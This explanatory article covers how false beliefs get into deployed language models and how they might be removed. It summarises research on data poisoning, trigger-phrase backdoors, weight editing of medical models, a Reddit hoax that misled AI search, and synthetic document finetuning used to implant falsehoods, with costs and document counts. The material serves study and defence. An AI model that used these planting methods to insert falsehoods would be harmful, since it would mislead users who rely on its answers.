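# Correcting false beliefs that training put into a deployed language model

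## How a false belief gets into a model and comes to light

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a text. It learns to do this from enormous collections of writing, and it can learn the false statements in them along with the true ones. Someone may have planted a false statement, or it may be an ordinary error. Often nobody notices the false belief until the model is in use. By then, other companies have built products on the model, and there may be copies on machines its developer doesn't know about. Correcting a false belief in a deployed model means removing it, or at least keeping it from doing damage, without retraining the model from scratch.

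An implanted belief is a false claim that a model learned in training, by design or by mistake, and treats as true, both when asked about it directly and when it bears on another task. The term leaves open whether a model believes anything in the way a person does.

A model might learn in training that cakes bake at 450°F (about 230°C), when the right figure for an ordinary cake is 350°F (about 175°C). Asked for a sponge recipe, it would write a fluent, confident one that burns the outside and leaves the middle raw. This example is useful because nobody disputes the right answer, and one can trace the error into the model's advice on baking times, burnt edges and which oven to choose. Researchers have planted much the same claim in models on purpose, in experiments on how firmly models hold beliefs.

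### From training text to product

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of general-purpose AI and its risks, describes the stages of developing a model. Developers first collect text and clean it, removing duplicates and some harmful material. In the next stage, pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples. When its predictions are wrong, an algorithm slightly adjusts its weights so that similar predictions will be less wrong. The weights are numbers that set the strengths of the connections between simple processing units arranged in layers. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, and it supplies most of the model's knowledge about the world, including facts such as oven temperatures.

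Finetuning trains a pretrained model further on a smaller set of chosen texts, such as example answers to typical questions or documents from one profession. Like pretraining, it changes the model's weights, so a falsehood can enter at either stage.

A deployed model runs inside a product. In the survey's example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that surrounds several models with a chat window, filters and web access. The weights ordinarily stay fixed while people use the product. A user who tells the chatbot that the cake burned may get an apology and a better recipe, but the next user gets a model with the same weights and the same false belief that the cake should bake at 450 degrees.

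A model's false belief that cakes should be baked at 450 degrees is a tendency. Given words about cakes and ovens, the arithmetic running through all the model's layers makes "450" a likely continuation. Nothing in the weights corresponds to a misprinted line in a cookbook, which an editor could strike out. The same weights also help produce "450" for pizza, where it is a good temperature, and help with countless sentences unrelated to cooking.

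Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, planted false biomedical facts by altering part of a single layer. Even that changed about 1.1% of the model's weights, or more than sixty million of the roughly six billion in GPT-J, one of the models they used. They describe a stored fact as a pair, in which a key (aspirin, say) retrieves a value (what aspirin treats). This is one of several accounts of how models store facts. Even if it is right, a layer holds a great many pairs in the same weights, so erasing those weights to remove one pair would erase the others too.

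### Four faults behind one wrong answer

A user who reads "bake at 450°F" sees the same sentence whichever of four things has gone wrong.

An attacker may have planted the false belief, either by posting many bad recipes online, where programs that gather training text can collect them, or by altering the weights of a freely available model, as Han and colleagues did, and uploading the result. In *What is AI poisoning?*, Mirjalili (2025) reports a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the developer Anthropic in which as few as 250 malicious files, among millions, could poison a model. That number does not apply to a false baking temperature, which has to compete with all the correct recipes in the same data. The study tested one narrow attack, in which a trigger phrase makes the model produce gibberish.

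A model can learn a false belief from an accidental error in its training data just as it can from a deliberate one. For example, software that reads scanned cookbooks might mistake a 3 for a 4, or the entries in a conversion table might be shifted by one row.

Some of a model's wrong answers were once correct. Prices, officeholders and drug guidance change, but a model's training data stop at a cutoff date. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trained Claude Haiku 4.5 on data up to July 2025 and Claude Fable 5 on data up to January 2026. A model also knows less about the months just before its cutoff. *Choosing a model*, Anthropic's guide for customers, lists training data up to July 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but rates the model's knowledge as most extensive and reliable only through January 2025.

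Finally, a false claim may come from a web page the product retrieved rather than from the model's weights. Many products search the web to answer questions and have the model write its answer from the pages they find. This route is easy to attack. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes research in which 13 words of retrieved text, on a site where users write the content, could fairly consistently turn an AI agent's output into spam.

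### Finding the source of the error

Routine quality tests are unlikely to expose a single false fact. Han and colleagues planted one in a model and found that its perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts ordinary text, did not change. The error tends to come to light when someone who already knows the right answer, such as a baker, complains. The complaint shows that an answer was wrong but doesn't explain the cause.

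The most useful check is to ask again with search off. If the 450 disappears, it probably came from a fetched page. If it stays, the weights become a more likely source, though standing instructions from the product's operator or notes saved from earlier conversations can also contain a false figure. Some products don't let users turn search off, so a cleaner test is to send the question straight to the model, with no tools or added instructions. Developers can already do this. In its model reports, Anthropic (2026) describes asking factual questions on 41 subjects without letting the model look anything up online, and running other tests both with and without the standing instructions of its chat product.

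Testers should also ask the question in several wordings, each in a fresh conversation so that one answer cannot influence the next. They can ask for the temperature, then for a whole recipe, then whether an oven that only reaches 400°F can bake cakes. Models sometimes guess when they lack an answer, and their guesses vary, perhaps 375°F one time and 325°F the next, whereas a learned falsehood tends to recur. When Han and colleagues rephrased their prompts, the false completions were still far more probable than before the attack. An error that appears only with one peculiar phrase suggests that an attacker has made that phrase a hidden trigger for the false answer.

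Comparing the model with an earlier version, if the developer still offers one, can help show when an error was introduced. Suppose the correct figure is 350, and last spring's model gives it but the current one gives 450. The training between the two versions introduced the error, so the developer knows which data to search first. If both give 450, the error is older, or both models learned it from the same bad source. For facts that change, the date the training data end usually explains the error. A model that names last year's minister is only out of date if its data stop before the election. The comparison is more useful with search off, because otherwise both models can repeat the same false page.

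None of these checks can distinguish a planted falsehood from an honest error. Someone has to inspect the training data to tell which it is. Two hundred new recipe sites with nearly identical wording would suggest a campaign, but a single badly scanned cookbook would not.

### The rabies hoax

A public case in June 2026 tested this kind of diagnosis. The group r/poisonai had started on the discussion site Reddit in January to feed AI models absurd inventions; AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) put its following at 46,000 by August. One of its inventions was that Donald Trump had died of rabies on June 7, 2026, after Vice President JD Vance infected him. By June 25 the search engine DuckDuckGo was presenting this as fact in Search Assist, a short AI-written answer shown with the search results. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), the answer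 cited a false article from a site called WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report. DuckDuckGo said that someone had "deliberately tricked" the feature, and fixed the result.

The evidence suggests that DuckDuckGo's Search Assist got the false Trump death story from search results, not from its model's weights. DuckDuckGo explains in its help pages that Search Assist scans the web for relevant content, writes a brief answer from what it finds, and links to one or two sources. In this case, one of the links led to the hoax. Several accounts instead attribute the error to the weights. OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), a machine-written entry in a register of AI incidents, blames poisoned training data, and AdNews wrote that DuckDuckGo's model had "absorbed" the claim.

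The dates also suggest that the model did not learn the claim in training. Only eighteen days passed between the supposed death and the press reports, and pretraining alone takes weeks or months. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI* (Dellinger, 2026) lists Claude Haiku 4.5 among the outside models behind the company's AI search tool and chatbot. That model's training data end eleven months before the hoax began, so it could not have learned the claim in training. Dellinger does not identify the model that wrote this particular answer, but the short interval makes it unlikely that any of the listed models had learned the claim. Asking the same model with search off would settle the question. Training does affect how readily a model repeats a ridiculous page, but that weakness in handling sources would not show that the model had learned anything about Trump and rabies.

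The diagnosis holds for June 2026 but may not hold for later models, because hoax pages stay on the web and the next round of data collection can pick them up. A false page that a model once fetched by search would then become a planted falsehood, which is harder to trace. A search answer shows its links, but Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* warns that citations and sources vanish once a claim is in the training data. The same column recounts a Guardian report on an Israeli-funded website that posed as an American think tank and published more than half a million words in nine days to try to sway chatbots. Poison Fountain, a project that began in January 2026, targets the training data directly by luring the crawlers that collect it. Futurism describes what it might do to models "in theory".

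None of these accounts documents a campaign getting a false belief into a commercial model's weights. Developers filter their data, and TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes poisoning such models as considerably harder than falsifying a Wikipedia paragraph. The danger is greater, according to the article, for the specialized models of hospitals and banks, which often learn from narrower data with fewer checks.

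### Who can repair what

What anyone can do about an implanted belief depends on whether they hold the weights, the training data, both or neither.

The developer of a closed model usually holds both the training data and the weights. It can search the data for the bad recipes, change the weights by whatever method it likes, and test the result against older versions. Customers reach the model through an API, a connection over which their software sends text to the developer's computers and gets text back, so the developer can replace the model once for all of them. Removing the bad pages and pretraining again is the thorough remedy, but developers can seldom afford it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers mostly keep models current by finetuning them further and linking them to databases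 of recent facts.

A company that finetunes an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, has those weights and its own finetuning data. It rarely has the pretraining data, so it can change the model without learning where the 450 came from. But it can compare its model with the original download, and if the original gives 350, the company's own training introduced the error. The error may also come from another group's finetuning. Han and colleagues describe a common chain in which one group downloads a model from a shared repository, finetunes it and uploads the result for others to use, and a falsehood introduced early can pass down the chain.

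A customer who can use a model only through an API controls what goes into it and what happens to the answer. The customer can add a standing instruction with the correct cooking temperature, attach a reliable cookbook, or check recipes before users see them. Some developers also sell finetuning through the API without handing over the weights. If finetuning isn't available, the customer has to report a fault in the model and wait for the developer to fix it. DuckDuckGo was in roughly this position because its AI features used other companies' models, but it could correct a fault in its own search feature without waiting for those companies. If the false claim had been in a supplier's weights, DuckDuckGo could only have masked it.

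False beliefs are hardest to correct in copies of a model that people have already downloaded. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, states that nobody can recall a model after release. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that versions become hard to trace as they spread, which limits later monitoring. The developer can publish a corrected model but cannot make anyone install it. A hospital that had finetuned the faulty model would have to repeat its own training on the replacement or repair the copy it has. The hospital is technically as free to change those weights as any other company that finetunes, but it may never learn that the model needs repair.

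## How firmly a model can hold a false belief

How hard a false belief is to correct depends partly on how firmly the model holds it. Two models might both write 450°F in a cake recipe, but one might drop the figure as soon as a user questions it, while the other might defend it, program an oven with it and use it to estimate a bakery's repair bills. A complaint about one bad recipe would look the same in either case, so researchers have had to develop other ways to measure the difference.

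### Two definitions of belief

Most researchers who plant beliefs in models define belief by behaviour. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, count a model as believing a fact when it acts as though it believes it. The behaviour has to stay the same across wordings and tasks. Anyone who can send the model questions can test for this. But somebody has to judge whether a long answer fits the false claim, and some answers fit neither the false claim nor the true one.

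The second definition uses the probabilities from which a model picks its words. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, define a belief as a learned preference between two competing answers, and measure it as

log p(true answer | question) − log p(false answer | question)

where p(true answer | question) is the probability the model gives to the true answer as the continuation of the question. Suppose a model gives "350" a probability of 0.6 and "450" a probability of 0.2. The difference between the natural logarithms is about 1.1, and because it is positive, the model prefers the truth. If the two probabilities change places, the result is −1.1. Each further unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

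Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The log probability of an answer is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, each one given the tokens before it. Long answers therefore tend to score lower than short ones, and the comparison is fairest when the two answers are about the same length, as "350" and "450" are. The measure can show a preference weakening while the model still answers correctly, but it compares only the two answers the researcher supplies. A model that gives "350" a probability of 0.0003 and "450" a probability of 0.0001 also scores 1.1, though it would almost certainly give some other answer.

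### Loosely connected tendencies

Perhaps a model has no single belief about cakes to measure. It may have one tendency when it writes recipes, another when it answers quiz questions and a third when it criticizes other people's recipes, and the three need not agree.

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence for this objection. The researchers trained a model on the false claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance rather than the square. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, but when asked to criticize a text containing that law, it correctly identified the law as false. There may be no answer to which of the two laws it "really" believed.

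The same researchers also told an ordinary model to pretend that a false claim was true, and it scored well on open questions and multiple-choice tests. Good scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence of belief. The pretence became apparent when they also told the model to scrutinize its own reasoning, and in scenarios where a false answer would do real harm. In those scenarios, the pretending model stuck to moderately plausible false claims much less often than a model trained on them.

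The objection is a good reason not to treat any one score as conclusive, but a weaker reason to stop measuring. Someone repairing the cake model can leave the philosophical question open, but needs to know whether the model uses 450 only in recipes or also in oven software, and whether it still gives 450 after a user objects. Slocum and colleagues call this belief depth, which covers how far the model uses a claim in related tasks, how well the claim survives challenge, and how closely the model's internal representation of it resembles that of true claims.

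### Planting twenty-four falsehoods

To measure belief depth, they planted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight chat model. They sorted the claims into four classes by how plausible a model would probably find them.

| Class | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
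| Event before the model's training data end | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down the LIV tour in 2022 |
| Event after the training data end | 5 | The US tariffs announced in April 2025 never took effect |

One of the nine egregious claims is that cakes should be baked at 450°F. It came with other bad advice, such as using frozen butter and a quarter cup of vanilla extract. For each claim, the researchers wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, with background, supporting reasons and consequences.

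Their main method was synthetic document finetuning (SDF), which trains a model further on many machine-written documents, all written as if the claim were true. A second language model lists kinds of document, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. It then generates ideas for specific documents of each kind, writes them, and critiques and revises them. The researchers trained Llama on 40,000 of these documents, each about 500 tokens long, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Llama learned by predicting the next token, as in pretraining. To save computation, the researchers used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones.

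Writing the documents cost about $80 per claim. The model usually began to believe a claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and using more documents strengthened belief most for the egregious claims.

Models trained on the false documents alone tended to raise the subject in answers to unrelated questions. Adding ordinary web pages to the training data reduced this, as did starting each synthetic document with a fixed marker that the model was not trained to predict. The model then brought up the subject mainly after the marker, but it still learned the false claim.

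The researchers compared SDF with two other ways of planting a claim. One was prompting, for which they had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 20 system prompts, each as persuasive as possible, and used the one that worked best. The other was AlphaEdit, a form of model editing that changes chosen weights so that the model gives a new answer about a subject, such as the best temperature for baking a cake. AlphaEdit works on single short statements, so the researchers had to split each description into one-sentence claims. That is an awkward use of the method, so its poor results below may understate how well it would make one simple correction.

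### Whether the claim spreads to other tasks

The first group of tests measured generality. Some gave the model practical jobs, such as writing code for a smart oven or building a web page with a recipe. Others were questions about consequences that didn't mention the claim, such as what safety rules a commercial bakery needs for hot equipment. The most indirect required rough estimates, such as a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long its ovens last and therefore on how hot they run. Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each answer better fitted the true version or the false one. The researchers discarded ambiguous answers, so the scores cover only the clear ones.

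Models given the false claims through prompting or SDF used them in practical tasks and in estimates several steps removed from the claims, though less reliably in the practical tasks when the claims were egregious. AlphaEdit mostly failed these tests. The SDF result is more surprising than the prompting result because the training documents looked like web pages and textbooks, while the tests looked like work assignments with software tools. SDF models trained only on English documents also gave the false answers to open questions just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as in English.

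The false claim spread further into other tasks when the training text was more varied. When the researchers trained a model on tens of thousands of paraphrases of one description, it answered direct questions much as before but used the claim far less in other tasks. An error that thousands of sites have copied from a single cookbook might therefore be less deeply held than one that appears in many kinds of writing.

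All the methods look more effective than they are on claims about events after the training data end, because the untreated model often already leaned towards the false version. The researchers had picked newsworthy events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, and a model trained before these surprises rated them as less likely to happen than not.

### Whether it survives a challenge

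Prompting and SDF appear to have similar effects until someone argues with the model. In one test, researchers opened the conversation by telling the model "You were just finetuned on something false" and asking it to answer from common sense and first principles. Belief fell a long way in the prompted models but only slightly in the SDF models.

For example, Kansas voters in August 2022 rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion rights from the state's constitution. After receiving the warning, the SDF model still reported that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, and cited "verified information". The prompted model answered that voters had rejected it, because its system prompt had changed what it said without replacing what it had learned.

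The researchers next showed each model an answer containing the false claim planted in it, said that a different model with some false beliefs had written the answer, and asked what was wrong. SDF models usually missed the falsehood unless it belonged to the least plausible class. The Kansas model questioned a detail, whether courts were still blocking a six-week abortion ban, then repeated the planted claim that the amendment had passed.

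In the debate test, Claude 4 Sonnet spent four turns pointing out contradictions and arguing that the claim was false. Most SDF models kept defending the claim, and some used details from the planted documents to argue for it. Prompted models often backed down. In the Kansas debate, the prompted model finally conceded that its story was "problematic", though it never fully withdrew the result.

Neither longer reasoning nor instructions to look for contradictions with other facts consistently weakened false beliefs in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to write out its reasoning before it answers. The researchers planted six claims and lengthened the reasoning in four ways, such as requiring up to 30 steps or asking the model to think aloud as if for a full working day. In one transcript about cakes, the model wrote that 350°F is the common advice, compared it with the planted figure of 450°F, and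 settled on 450°F after nearly 1,000 tokens of reasoning.

Reversals partway through the reasoning were rare, at 10% or less. They usually went from false to true on egregious claims but from true to false on more plausible ones, so the extra reasoning sometimes made the answer worse. Slocum and colleagues suspect that training for reasoning gives models little incentive to question what they already believe. They also limited the test to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning, because Qwen began to repeat itself beyond that. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, so this finding about reasoning is among the most likely to be out of date. Across models with 1 billion to 72 billion weights, larger ones believed the planted claims at least as firmly as smaller ones.

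Retrieved documents had much more effect than argument. Belief in the false claims dropped substantially when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth. But when the same search returned the false account to an untreated model, that model shifted about as strongly toward the false claims. The drop is therefore better evidence that models readily defer to what they retrieve than that the planted belief was weak.

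### What the model represents as true

A model could learn to repeat a falsehood while some part of its internal activity still represented the statement as false. Researchers look for this with a truth probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity while it processes a statement to predict whether the model treats that statement as true.

Slocum and colleagues first trained an ordinary probe to tell true statements from false ones using the activity in one of Llama's middle layers. The training set was 200 statements about real people, places and companies, half of which put their subject in the right category and half in the wrong one. They then ran the probe on pairs of statements about the planted claims, one true and one false. A claim counted as believed only if the probe classified the false statement as true and the true statement as false. Most SDF claims passed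 this test, apart from the most egregious, but so did most prompted claims.

That result fits poorly with the debates, in which the prompted models gave up their claims. Sutradhar and Roger used a smaller model and a different measure, and their result matched the behaviour more closely. They translated the model's middle layers into words and counted how often words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared. The count was high when an ordinary model's prompt contained a falsehood and low when an SDF model processed its own implanted fact. They also warn that a good score on a measure of belief means less once someone has trained the model to do well on that measure, which applies equally to repairs.

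The adversarial probe is a stricter test. Slocum and colleagues explain that an ordinary probe is trained only on facts that the model picked up naturally, whereas an adversarial probe is also trained on implanted facts, so it can use any feature that sets implanted falsehoods apart. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and included another 20 facts that they had not implanted. They trained each probe on 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. The implanted true facts served as a control, because without them a probe could have done well just by recognizing traces of the machine-written training text.

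The adversarial probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all five false events dated after the training data ended and three of the five dated before. For those eight claims, the researchers found no consistent direction in the model's activity that separated the false claim from real knowledge. These probes are linear, so a nonlinear classifier might still find a difference.

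Even when an adversarial probe flags a claim as false, the model may still believe it. The researchers analyzed one such probe and found that it relied partly on features associated with hypothetical scenarios and partly on features associated with normality. The synthetic documents used words of surprise much more often than web pages do, so the probe may have been responding to the excited tone in which the model had learned the claim.

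### Mixing true statements with false ones

Every synthetic document in those experiments supported the false claim. Real training data usually contain the right answer as well, and Churina and colleagues studied what happens when a model trains on both. They took 52 well-established facts and gave each a plausible wrong answer, such as the tiger instead of the cheetah as the fastest animal, or 78 instead of 79 as the atomic number of gold. They wrote both versions in many styles, from encyclopedia entries to forum posts, and continued pretraining four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights, on different mixtures of the two.

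When 10% of the examples were false, the models gave the planted answer 5–9% of the time. At 50% false, they gave it 27–33% of the time. At 90% and above, the rate passed 55% in every model and peaked at about 64% in the largest. (The abstract gives "over 55%" for the whole range from 50% up, which overstates the result at 50%.) Answers that matched neither version stayed at roughly 25–35% throughout, so more false examples made the models wrong more often but not much less certain.

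These percentages don't carry over to ordinary training, because the experiment's training text contained only statements about the 52 target facts. In an ordinary training set, statements about oven temperatures are scattered among billions of sentences about other things. The experiment is good evidence that the balance between true and false statements matters, but developers can't use it to estimate how many recipes with wrong temperatures would change a commercial model's answer.

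Training on such a narrow range of text also did damage by itself. The researchers blame the false facts for a fall in the models' scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. But when they trained the 3-billion-weight model on true statements alone, its score fell by 0.15 to 0.17, while the scores of its poisoned versions fell by 0.12 to 0.16 on average. At that size, at least, the restricted training text explains the fall about as well as the falsehoods do.

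A model's preference stayed level over a long stretch of training and then jumped to the false answer. When all the examples were false, a shift was visible after about 1,000 of some 12,000 training steps. A developer who trains a model on new data in batches could find the right answer at one check and the wrong one at the next. Early in training, the models could also produce fluent justifications for the false answers. One explanation was that helium has atomic number 4 because its nucleus contains four protons. Later in training, the models still gave the false answers, but their explanations broke down into repetition.

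Churina and colleagues also traced where in the network the answer changed. They converted the activity at each layer into word preferences, as if that layer were the last. In the 36-layer model with 3 billion weights, the false answers took over mainly from layer 25 onward. On the question about the fastest animal, "cheetah" scored higher in the poisoned model through layer 24, but "tiger" overtook it at about layer 28 and was far ahead by the end. When all the examples were false, the average preference at the final layer was −7.3, or odds of nearly 1,500 to 1 for the false answer. With an even mixture of true and false examples, it was −1.5, or about 4.5 to 1.

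Only weak evidence supports the idea that the truth survives in the earlier layers and that a repair need only deal with the last few. The researchers lean towards this view, and suggest that poisoning may disrupt the final choice of answer more than the stored knowledge. But averaged over all 52 questions, the middle layers favoured neither answer by much, and on a question about zebras, the false answer was already ahead by layer 9.

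They then tried to restore the right answers by patching. Just before the poisoned model answered, they replaced the activity at one point in one of its layers with the activity from a clean version of the model. This restored the preference for the truth in up to 56.8% of cases and worked best in the late layers. It worked less well the more strongly a model preferred the false answer, especially in the larger of the two models they patched (a correlation of −0.74, compared with −0.58 in the smaller). Patching is a way to study a model rather than a remedy, because it changes no weights and needs a clean copy running alongside. A developer whose model learned the error in its original pretraining would have no such copy.

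### Plausible falsehoods are the hardest

The most useful finding for repair is that the planted claims models found most plausible were also the ones they kept believing under argument, missed when checking a text for errors, and held without the adversarial probes detecting them. Before planting the claims, Slocum and colleagues measured the probability the model gave to each false answer. On most tests, that probability alone accounted for about 60% of the variation in how well the claims took hold. The model's own ratings of each claim's plausibility, from 1 to 10, predicted much less.

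The false claim about baking a cake at 450°F is therefore probably not the worst case, even though Qwen held it firmly. A developer would worry more about a slightly wrong drug dose or a reversed vote result. Nothing else the model has learned contradicts such a claim strongly enough to expose it, so asking the model to check itself is least likely to help with these more worrying errors. Churina and colleagues report a partial exception, in which poisoning shifted common, concrete facts further than specialized ones. But all of their false answers were plausible by design, so their experiment provides little evidence about absurd ones.

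Both studies implant a false belief in a model whose beliefs are mostly true, and neither tests a full repair, which would start with the false belief and replace it with the truth. Any conclusion about repair is therefore an inference. If a claim is easier to implant when the model already assigns it a high probability, then restoring 350°F should be easier than implanting 450°F was, because the rest of the training data contains many recipes for cakes baked at 350°F. That advantage disappears when the false figure is the only one in the training data, as it might be for the dose of a rarely prescribed drug.

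## What would count as a repair

Suppose the developer of the cake model makes a change, asks about sponge cake again and gets "350°F". Several quite different states of the model could produce that answer, so a developer who calls the model repaired has to say which one they mean.

### Four outcomes

An override changes the answer without changing the weights. A standing instruction or a retrieved cookbook supplies 350, but the model would still answer 450 without it. Suppression stops the model from giving either figure, so it refuses, says it doesn't know or answers vaguely. Replacement substitutes the true belief for the false one, so the model uses 350 in oven software and bakery budgets just as it used 450 before. Undoing makes the model match a reference model trained in the same way but never on the false claim.

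For cakes, replacement and undoing lead to the same figure, but the developer judges replacement by whether it agrees with the facts about baking, and undoing by whether it agrees with another model, which may have errors of its own.

Much of the research literature uses "unlearning" for several of these outcomes. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) object to this in *Position*. Some of the methods they list make chosen answers less probable, others scramble the model's internal activity on a topic, and others train it to reply "I don't know". All of these can stop a model from giving the unwanted answers, but none aims to match a model retrained without the data. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, separates removal from suppression by purpose. Data protection law may require removal, while suppression may be enough to keep harmful knowledge out of a model's answers.

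Replacement is harder to recognize than suppression, because a model can learn to state a claim without treating it as true. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) finetuned the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B on false versions of twelve facts, one at a time. Every finetuned model gave the false version when asked. In some of them, a truth probe of the model's internal representations still ranked the true version well above the false one, and those models also gave the most harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to unrelated questions (a correlation of 0.96, leaving out one outlier). The researchers conclude that developers should check an update for belief as well as recall. Their models started with the true versions, so it is an inference that a model trained to say 350 while still representing 450 as true would have the same side effects.

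### The cake in numbers

The table below gives invented probabilities for a model's replies when someone asks how hot the oven should be for a cake. The remaining probability goes to other replies. The last column is the log-probability difference that Churina and colleagues use to measure belief.

| State of the model | "350" | "450" | Difference of logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 0.85 | 0.03 | 3.3 |
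| After the fault | 0.10 | 0.80 | −2.1 |
| Overridden, with the instruction | 0.92 | 0.05 | 2.9 |
| Overridden, instruction removed | 0.10 | 0.80 | −2.1 |
| Suppressed | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.0 |
| Replacement half finished | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.1 |
| Replaced | 0.90 | 0.02 | 3.8 |
| Undone | 0.82 | 0.04 | 3.0 |

The suppressed model almost never gives either figure and is no more likely to give one than the other, which is how an ignorant model would answer. A difference of zero between the two probabilities does not establish ignorance by itself, since a model that gave each figure a probability of 0.48 would also score zero and would be wrong about half the time. Low probabilities don't establish it either, because the belief may still be stored in a suppressed model's weights.

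In the half-finished replacement, 350 is the most probable answer, so a product that always picks the most probable answer would say 350 every time and pass a simple test. A product that samples answers in proportion to their probabilities would give the false figure, 450, in 44 of every 100 conversations. That figure is still about fifteen times as probable as it was before the fault. The override looks much better in the table while the instruction is present, but the model's own preference hasn't changed. The models that Slocum and colleagues prompted with falsehoods often dropped them when challenged, and a corrective prompt might fail that way too.

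Each row also describes only one question in one format, so a developer could get different rows for the same model by testing it in different formats. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained Qwen on wrong answers to sets of questions in subjects such as mathematics and cooking. The model then wrote wrong answers to open questions but still gave the right option a higher probability in multiple-choice tests.

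### The reference model as a standard

Retraining without the false documents is the clearest way to undo their effect, because documents that were never in the training data cannot have shaped the weights. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers call this the "gold standard", but keeps the term in quotation marks because retraining does not guarantee what the new model will output. A model can still generalize to something that resembles the removed material.

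Where retraining costs too much, Yoon and colleagues would accept a stand-in if the developer states what it approximates. If the error entered during finetuning, the developer could repeat only the finetuning, without the bad documents. Other stand-ins are a smaller model retrained from scratch and the last version saved before the error. The saved version needs no further training, but it lacks everything true that the model learned afterwards. This makes it a fair standard for facts that rarely change, such as the temperature for baking a cake, but a poor one for last month's news.

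Retraining also gives a slightly different model each time. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) taught small models invented facts and then built reference models that had never seen some of them. When they retrained the reference models, the scores for nine in ten facts changed by no more than 0.93 on the log scale in the typical model family, or a factor of about 2.5 in probability. In the noisiest family, the limit was 2.92 on the log scale. The undone model's 0.04 for "450" in the cake table is therefore as good as the original 0.03.

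Common suppression methods missed this target because they made the forgotten facts much less probable than the reference models did. They also damaged what the models should have kept. Other repaired models matched the reference on the wordings used in training but still produced the facts when Yang and Yeung rephrased the questions.

A model whose outputs almost perfectly match a reference model's may still retain some of what it was meant to lose. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone, then trained the first to imitate the second until their outputs almost coincided. When both models were then trained on Korean text, the imitator learned it much faster. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) likewise reports that matching outputs does not guarantee that a model's internal representations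 match those of a retrained one. Korean is a skill rather than a false claim, but a cake model might similarly give all the reference model's answers and still retain traces of 450.

### Untraining and unlearning

A reference model is one that never trained on "the false claim", a phrase that could mean either the documents the developer has found or every document that makes the claim. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun et al., 2026) uses "untraining" for removing the effect of particular examples and "unlearning", in a narrower sense than usual, for removing the whole pattern that those examples represent.

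The formal definition of untraining comes from Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020), in *Descent-to-Delete*, who adapted it from work on privacy. Let D be all the training data and S the forget set, the examples whose effect the developer wants to remove. What remains, D ∖ S, is the retain set. A is the training procedure, and U is the repair procedure, which starts from the trained model A(D). The repair is (ε, δ)-unlearning, in the older terminology, if for every set R of possible models

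Pr[A(D ∖ S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] + δ

Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D ∖ S) ∈ R] + δ

The definition compares probabilities because both procedures involve chance, such as in the order of training examples. Let R be all the models that prefer 450 to 350, and suppose retraining without S produces such a model 1% of the time. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, the repair procedure must produce one between about 0.8% and 1.2% of the time. If ε and δ are both zero, nobody could tell from the finished model whether the developer had repaired it or retrained it.

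Neel and colleagues proved that their methods meet this definition for convex models, a simple class in which training cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. Large language models are not convex, so the proof does not cover them, and the definition remains a target. The researchers also distinguish a strict version of the definition, which covers everything the developer stores, from a looser one that covers only what it publishes. A developer who met only the looser version could publish a clean cake model and later build the next one from an internal copy that still favours 450.

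For unlearning, Triantafillou and colleagues change the model that the repaired model is compared with. Let S_full be every example in D that expresses the unwanted pattern, and let S be the ones the developer has. The repair procedure still receives only S, but it must produce a model indistinguishable from A(D ∖ S_full), the model trained without any of the examples in S_full.

Suppose 1,000 training documents give the wrong baking temperature for cakes, 450°F, and 500 give the right one, 350°F. The developer has found 100 of the false documents. Untraining those 100 should produce a model like one trained on the remaining 1,400. False documents would make up 64% of that set, down from 67%, so even a model that had been untrained perfectly would very probably still answer 450°F.

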